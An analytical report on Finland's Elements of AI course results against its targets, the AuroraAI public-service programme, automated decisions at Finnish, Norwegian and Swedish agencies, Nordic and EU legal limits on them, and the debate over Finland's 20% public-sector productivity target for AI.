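The team reached its original target of training 54,000 people in Finland within four months, according to Computer Weekly's *Finland globalises AI training programme*, and then raised its ambition to 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people. But only 10,500 people had finished the course by December 2018, and at least 4,000 of them lived outside Finland. That leaves at most about 6,500 graduates in Finland, or 12% of the original target.

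### The EU target

Finland wanted to train 1% of EU citizens, originally by the end of 2021. The results for May 2021 come from the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course now available in 22 EU countries*. Across the EU, 244,902 people had enrolled, or 0.055% of the population, and 15.9% of them completed the course. With about 447 million people in the EU, the target and the result compare like this:

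- target: 1% × 447 million ≈ 4.5 million people
- enrolled: 244,902 ÷ 4.5 million ≈ 5% of the target
- completed: 15.9% × 244,902 ≈ 39,000, or just under 0.9% of the target

Judging the course at that date is a little unfair, because the pandemic had delayed many national launches and Spain and Slovenia had joined only in April. But the course has remained far short of Finland's target, which covered only people in the EU. The number of graduates worldwide by March 2024 was only about 3.5% of that target, and even the 2 million worldwide sign-ups by 2026 were less than half of it.

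Finland's €1.68 million gift was still cheap, at about €43 for each of the 39,000 completions, and every later graduate lowers the average. The figure leaves out translation costs and the work of local partners. It also includes some people who would have taken the course anyway, since Sweden, Estonia and Germany already had their own versions.

In the same announcement, the university's rector, Sari Lindblom, said that about 2% of Finns had completed the course, but she probably meant that they had enrolled. Two per cent of Finland's 5.5 million people is 110,000, and that many Finns cannot have finished, because only a little over 80,000 people worldwide had done so by then. In a later statement, *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*, the Finnish government said that more than 2% of Finns had "attended", which is believable. Finland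 was far ahead of the rest of the EU on enrolment, with roughly 36 times the EU share.

The Nordic Labour Journal's *Finland wants to teach the world more about AI* gives a higher figure for Finland, 3%. It also lists the course length as half an hour instead of about 30 hours, so it's best not to rely on the article. None of these numbers shows whether 54,000 Finns have finished the course.

### Sweden, Denmark and Norway

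Sweden was the first country after Finland to adopt the course nationally, in May 2019. Linköping University became its academic partner, and Vinnova paid part of the cost. By 2021 about 33,000 people had signed up for the Swedish version, or 0.3% of the population, and 19.4% of them had finished.

Linköping offers two credits to anyone who finishes the online course and passes a six-question test under their own login. Nearly half of those who register for credits get them. But people can register after finishing the online part, so the group includes many who had already done most of the work, which makes the high rate weaker evidence for offering credits. Students mostly complained about the administration. They had to create at least three accounts on different systems, and some said this took longer than the course material.

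Denmark got its version in spring 2021 as part of the EU gift. Norway and Iceland, which are outside the EU, also have national versions, according to the German Elements of AI site, *Möchten Sie mehr über KI erfahren?*

Other countries have done more to build the course into existing teaching. Seventeen Czech universities use it, and 11,498 of the 37,288 people enrolled in the country (31%) have earned a certificate, according to prg.ai's *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong*. The share was about 20% in 2023. Luxembourg adds support sessions with experts. Credits and teachers probably help people finish, although students who need the credits would be more likely to finish anyway.

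### Who takes part and what they learn

The course has attracted a broader range of people than most computer science teaching. About 40% of participants are women, which the course's makers say is more than double the usual share, and a quarter are over 45. In the EU rollout, nearly 12% were over 65, which is well below their share of the population (about a fifth) but respectable for an online technical course. In Linköping's credit course, the average age was 33 and the oldest student was 83.

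Much less is known about what students learn. Linköping's students gave the course 4.4 out of 5 in 2020, and users of the course-rating site Class Central gave it 4.8. These ratings measure satisfaction among people who chose the course, and those who gave up early are less likely to have left one. Heintz ran the Swedish version and Roos leads the course itself, so their study is reliable on how the course works but is not an independent evaluation. The exercises test knowledge, but without a test at the start they can't show how much of it was new. A chatbot can now answer most of the exercises, so a certificate from 2026 is weaker evidence of knowledge than one from 2019.

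*We Are AI* (2025) surveyed 30 people before and after another public course, which covered AI and its responsible use. Two thirds said their understanding had improved substantially or very substantially, and everyone reported at least a moderate improvement. Yet most still called their understanding of algorithms fuzzy or moderate. The group was tiny and the participants judged themselves, but it is plausible that a short course can make people more confident about AI without making the technical part clear.

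A government could learn more about the course's effects without closing it to anyone. It could invite a random sample of residents to enrol, then a year later give the same test to them and to a similar group that was not invited.

### Is a short general course worth it?

The best argument for the course is that it helps citizens take part in democratic decisions about AI. Its final chapter presents the distribution of AI's benefits as a political question, not a technical one. Roos argues that teachers and researchers cannot make such decisions for other people, and he wants the public to become more active about AI rather than more positive. A citizen who understands false alarms can better question an agency that wants to screen benefit claims with software. At a few euros per enrolment, the course would be worth the money even if it had this effect on relatively few people.

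People have to choose to take the course, which weakens the argument. Those willing to spend 30 hours on AI in their free time are often already interested, while the 2017 plan promised AI literacy to everyone. No one has measured an effect on jobs or votes, and Mandag Morgen's suggestion that the course helped raise AI use in Finnish organisations remains a guess. Roos himself calls literacy "necessary but not sufficient".

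Finland has also used the course to promote itself. The Finland Promotion Board (2019) included it in material for presenting the country abroad, embassies helped to launch it, and a foreign ministry official praised it for strengthening Finland's image in education, gender equality and technology. A large number of sign-ups is as useful for this promotion as a large number of graduates, which may help explain why officials have been so careless about distinguishing the two.

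### AI skills in 2025 and 2026

In Sweden, the company Sana has backed a different approach, which gives large numbers of people free access to AI tools and lets them experiment. Organisations from Finland have asked about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *What happens when you give millions of people free access to AI*. Roos is sceptical of relying on access alone and cites One Laptop per Child, a project founded in 2005 whose backers expected too much from handing out computers.

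In a September 2026 survey of Finns aged 11 to 17, 78% used AI, and more than half said they had learned about it by trying it out, according to Xinhua's *Widespread AI use among Finnish youth raises safety, literacy concerns* (2026). About a third found it hard to recognise AI-generated images and videos, and many had received little guidance at school. The survey shows that access and practice left large gaps in young people's skills, though it does not show that lessons would have helped.

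Finland's newer efforts therefore concentrate on children. Generation AI, a research project by three universities (2022–2028), makes teaching materials and simple tools that let pupils train a classifier, a program that sorts images or other data into categories. Its €5.4 million budget is more than three times what Finland spent on the EU gift. In August 2026 the telecoms companies Elisa and Nokia, together with a foundation, announced AI lessons for up to 19,000 sixth-year pupils in the first year, according to Telecompaper's *Elisa and Nokia support scheme to teach Finnish pupils AI literacy*. That maximum is roughly a third of the age group.

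An unpublished report proposes a "citizen's AI passport" for the wider public, according to Cedar News' *Julkistamaton tekoälyraportti esittää kansalaisille tekoälypassia* (2026). It would be a voluntary online course, like Elements of AI, but schools and libraries could use it too. A teacher could take a whole class through it, including pupils who would not have signed up on their own.

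## Bringing AI into public services

AuroraAI was the Finnish state's main attempt to build an AI service for citizens. It began in the 2017 plan as linked customer-service robots, and the Ministry of Finance developed it into a system for matching people to services at turning points in their lives. The programme spent nearly €10 million in three years.

### How AuroraAI was meant to work

According to Valtiovarainministeriö (2019), the Finnish Ministry of Finance, a preliminary study from September 2018 to February 2019 tested the idea on three "life events": moving to another town to study, keeping up one's skills for work, and the well-being of children and parents when family relationships change. The ministry chose life events because people in these situations often need help from several offices that do not share information.

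The full programme ran from January 2020 to the end of 2022. Tupasela, in *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI*, reproduces a slide from 2020 that sets out the planned process, roughly as follows:

1. Public and private providers register their services in a shared network.
2. Analysts use surveys and other data to sort people facing the same life event into groups with similar well-being.
3. A user answers questions about their own situation.
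4. An algorithm compares the user's situation with the available services and recommends some of them.
5. Users' feedback improves later recommendations through machine learning.

The most ambitious version gave each citizen a "digital twin", a data model of the person that could help them choose between possible futures.

The plan soon ran into problems that better software could not solve. Excluding private providers might have been anti-competitive, but stakeholders worried that a network open to them could recommend crystal healing to cancer patients. Privacy law restricted the use of personal data, without which the recommendations were likely to be too general to help anyone. The developers also considered rewarding users for reaching personal goals, but dropped the idea because the state would have had to decide what counted as a good life.

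### What Finland got for the money

AuroraAI spent €9.7 million of its €11.2 million budget, according to the programme's final report, *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti* (Ruostetsaari, 2023). The ministry set aside another €750,000 for maintenance and small improvements in 2023. About 85% of the budget went to technology. The Digital and Population Data Services Agency built a recommendation engine, a shared interface for connecting services and an account for managing user profiles. The state-owned company DigiFinland made a chatbot and a questionnaire game. In early 2023, its two customers for these were the police and the prison service.

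The public saw very little of this. The network operated only as an add-on to Zekki, a website where teenagers and young adults answer ten questions about their lives, according to FCAI's *What we learned from AuroraAI* (2023). Social workers had compiled Zekki's ordinary advice by hand. In some larger municipalities, such as Helsinki and Oulu, AuroraAI added its own recommendation, which was always outreach youth work, whatever the user had answered.

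Tupasela, a sociologist who sat on the programme's ethics board, writes that AuroraAI never produced an AI-driven system. This seems to contradict the final report, which lists a recommendation engine whose code the agency published. The two accounts can both be right if the engine worked but had only one service to recommend, because it then could not have learned from its users which service to suggest.

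The consultancies Owal Group and 4Front, which evaluated the programme for the ministry, were more favourable. They concluded that it had delivered what the ministry ordered and had broadly met its goals, although the goals were so general that this was hard to judge. They also criticised its slow start and weak steering, and noted that few people outside its core group knew what it had produced. In their survey, 59% of respondents said that the programme had clear and determined leadership. They relied on documents and on the views of staff, partners and stakeholders, so their evaluation provides little evidence about whether citizens reached the right service sooner.

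On 16 February 2023, the programme's steering group called AuroraAI a success and declared it finished, according to the meeting's minutes (Valtiovarainministeriö, *AuroraAI-ohjelman ohjausryhmä, 6. kokous*, 2023). The agency was supposed to maintain and develop the network, but in October it was announced that the network would go offline at the end of the year.

Low take-up is the most likely reason. A cost-benefit analysis had found that the benefits depended heavily on how many organisations used the network, and Zekki was the only service that used it. The pilots had revealed the need for improvements that the programme had neither the time nor the money to make. One of the main consulting companies had also left during the programme because it was unclear what it was supposed to produce.

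Niko Ruostetsaari, the ministry official who wrote the final report, defended AuroraAI at a panel in November 2023 as an experiment that had taught the state a lot about the law on government data. He said that such a system could warn people that their passports were about to expire, or tell taxpayers that another agency handled their problem. AuroraAI did neither. At the same event, Tupasela asked whether such services needed AI. Passport reminders clearly don't, since they require only an expiry date and an address.

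Denmark began with smaller projects. Under its 2019 strategy, municipalities and regions tested AI on particular tasks in what the government called signature projects. Forty started between 2020 and 2022, in fields such as health care, social services and employment. A trial tied to an existing task is easier to judge than a national platform, because the hospital or office already knows how long the work takes without AI. However, a successful trial in one of Denmark's 98 municipalities benefits the others only once they adopt the system too.

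### Three agencies that automated their work

The think tank Demos Helsinki studied systems in regular use for FEPS's *AI, automation, and public authority* (2026). It screened 11 Nordic authorities, then used interviews and documents to examine one authority each in Finland, Norway and Sweden. FEPS is a foundation close to Europe's social democratic parties, and its partners in the programme include trade unions. The Kalevi Sorsa Foundation coordinates the work in Finland. These sponsors have an interest in civil servants' working conditions, which could have influenced the conclusions.

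The Finnish Immigration Service has gradually extended automated decisions since 2016 and now uses them for eight types of residence permit. Its staff spend more of their time on complicated cases, quality control and testing the systems, according to Finér (2026), in *Raportti*. Automation was meant to speed up decisions as well as save staff time. Delays had left applicants in uncertainty and made some foreign students miss the start of their courses, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020).

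Norway's welfare agency, NAV, has automated sick-pay decisions since 2018. Before that, one worker could handle more than 100 cases in a day. Now one worker can handle fewer than ten, because software processes the easy cases and the remaining ones take much more time.

Sweden's employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, introduced a machine-learning system in 2020 to help decide which jobseekers need more personal support. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but they must give separate reasons if they depart from the system's recommendation. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, especially for a busy caseworker. Johannes Mikkonen of Demos Helsinki objects that caseworkers remain responsible for decisions they may have little influence over. The rule is useful because written reasons can also expose a caseworker's own prejudice, but it would be fairer if caseworkers also had to give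 reasons for following a doubtful recommendation.

### Why automating half the cases may save little time

NAV's figures seem to show productivity falling by nine tenths, but they compare different kinds of work. An invented benefits office with similar rates shows what happens. It receives 100 easy cases, which one worker can handle at 100 a day, and 100 hard cases, which take the same worker a day for every 10:

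- easy cases: 100 ÷ 100 = 1 working day
- hard cases: 100 ÷ 10 = 10 working days

Software that decides every easy case removes half the caseload but only 1 of the 11 days of work, or about 9%. The office then finishes the same 200 cases in 10 days, a 10% rise in productivity. But the number of cases each worker decides falls from about 18 a day to 10, so a manager who looked only at that number would wrongly conclude that the staff had become slower.

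Automation also creates new work, which reduces the gain. If testing and quality control take half a day for every 200 cases, the total is 10.5 days and productivity rises by less than 5%. The mix of cases matters even more. An office with 1,000 easy cases and 100 hard ones would spend 10 of its 20 working days on the easy ones, so automating them could save half its time. NAV's two rates do not show how much time it saved, because that also depends on how many easy cases it had.

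### What the law lets software decide

Finnish law allows authorities to make decisions without human involvement only through rule-based automation. Amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act that took effect in May 2023 require these decisions to follow rules that people have drawn up in advance. If a case needs individual judgement, an official must make that judgement first. The person concerned must normally be able to ask the authority for a free review.

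An agency can still use machine learning to help an official, for example by summarising an application, as long as the official decides. In the invented office, the law therefore rules out full automation for nearly all of the hard cases. Software can take over the one day of easy work, but any saving in the other ten days has to come from helping people work faster.

The other countries set different limits on automated decisions. Norway lets NAV automate decisions, but those based on discretionary criteria can be automated only when the outcome is beyond doubt. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act permits automated decisions without prescribing a technique. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies in all four countries and generally forbids significant decisions about people based solely on automated processing, but national law can allow exceptions if there are safeguards.

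Having a person approve each decision may not be enough to avoid these rules. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to the Swedish employment service if its caseworkers almost always follow the system's recommendations.

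Demos Helsinki also wants authorities to be able to monitor their systems and correct errors, and citizens to understand decisions well enough to challenge them. This takes technical and purchasing expertise as well as lawyers. Mikkonen warns in Demokraatti's *Tekoäly ei ole oikotie säästöihin* (2026) that without that expertise, public bodies will become dependent on the companies that sell them the systems.

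### The aim of 20% higher productivity

In June 2026 Juha Majanen, the top civil servant at Finland's Ministry of Finance, called for the whole public sector, including health and social services, to run on AI by 2031. He told the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat that Finland had no alternative to adopting AI as widely and quickly as possible. The ministry expected productivity to rise by at least 20%, according to Demokraatti's *Tutkija kansliapäällikön tekoäly-hallintohaaveista* (2026).

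CNA reports that the change would affect about 700,000 public employees. If productivity rose by 20%, the same services would take only 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) of the current labour. That would free the working time of about 117,000 people, and the state could use the gain to improve services, cope with an ageing population or cut spending.

Jarkko Levasma, the ministry's head of IT and the leader of the AI project, later told the same newspaper that the figure came from the best possible scenario and had no proper calculation behind it. A best case is an upper limit, so "at least 20%" is indefensible. Levasma had also chaired the steering group of AuroraAI, whose evaluators recommended clear and measurable goals for future programmes. The new aim is clearer than any of AuroraAI's, but many public services have no market price, so the ministry still has to define what it will count as output.

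The government's ministerial committee on economic policy adopted the number anyway, setting a target of 20% "on average" by 2031, according to Sovala and Vertanen (2026) in *Kommentti VM:n virkamiespuheenvuoroon*. An average is more sensible than a minimum because some offices have far more routine work than others. Anna-Kaisa Ikonen, the minister for local government, called the target realistic.

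Teemu Roos, the lead instructor of Elements of AI, disagreed. He said that studies of AI adoption had typically found productivity gains of only a few per cent, and he saw no reason for the public sector to do much better. He also found it odd for a civil servant to claim that there were no alternatives.

Early research generally found gains of a few per cent. In a large Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, workers in 11 occupations surveyed in late 2023 and 2024 reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time. But those workers mostly used chatbots to write and look things up. The AI agents of late 2026 can do far more, so the early results are a poor guide to what the technology could do by 2031. The Nordic cases are even older, since the three agencies introduced their systems between 2016 and 2020.

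The invented office shows how the ministry could be right. To raise productivity by 20%, the office must finish its 200 cases in about 9.2 days (11 ÷ 1.2). If software decides all the easy cases, each worker has to finish about 11 hard cases a day instead of 10. An agent that reads the file, finds missing documents and drafts the decision could plausibly save that much time, even though an official would have to check its work. This is a better argument for the target than a best-case scenario, but it depends on the mix of cases and does not easily apply to nurses or teachers, who spend much of their day with people.

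### Whose AI would Finland use?

Majanen proposed a shared AI platform for the public sector that would use a Finnish cloud to run whichever model was best at the time. Roos said this was not technically possible at present, because the leading American companies treat their models as trade secrets and would not put them where Finns could inspect them. One alternative was a contract like those Microsoft has offered, which provide OpenAI's models while keeping the data in Europe. Roos noted that because Microsoft is an American company, such a promise might not hold in every situation. He also warned that prices were hard to compare, because the leading companies often sold their products well below cost.

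Roos's technical objection is too strong. Google has offered its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres since 2025, with protections for the model. The worry about dependence is harder to dismiss, because Finland would still need the supplier's permission and updates.

Majanen replied that the models could well be European, Nordic or even Finnish. This partly answers the worry about dependence, but it conflicts with the promise of always using the best model on the market, at least while the best ones are American. Roos suggested using small and medium-sized open models, which agencies could run securely on their own computers, for some tasks. Such models would probably be good enough for sorting letters or checking that an application is complete.

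Holmberg (2026), in *Tekoäly voi myös kasvattaa kuluja*, welcomed the attempt to coordinate public AI projects but asked whether it could become the biggest money pit of all time. Sundman (2026), in *Analyysi*, argued that people in the Finnish debate took AI companies' marketing at face value.

### The ministry's paper of October 2026

After Levasma's admission, the ministry planned to publish three scenarios for AI's effects in its autumn policy paper. The paper came out on 7 October under the slogan "Trust in the future", and its tone was unusually optimistic for a ministry that normally warns about debt (Demokraatti, *Luota tulevaan, sanoo VM*, 2026). As an outside check, Niku Määttänen, who chairs Finland's Economic Policy Council, looked for anything crazy in the ministry's impact estimates, according to Kaarenoja's *Päästiin pois sieltä powerpointtien tasolta* (2026).

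Finland has excellent public registers, but they are scattered, and agencies need a separate arrangement each time they want to combine them. AuroraAI never solved this problem. One of the ministry's proposals is for Statistics Finland to run a secure service where researchers and authorities could analyse register data together. Developers could also use it to test AI models without exposing sensitive data to the open internet.

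The ministry estimates that this service would cost €18 million to build and €4 million a year to run, and would bring productivity gains of €11 million a year. With a net gain of €7 million a year, it would pay for itself in about two and a half years. Markus Sovala and Ville Vertanen support the plan and call the 20% target tough but at least partly achievable. Both are senior managers at Statistics Finland, which would get the work. Still, anyone can later compare these estimates with the service's actual costs and savings.
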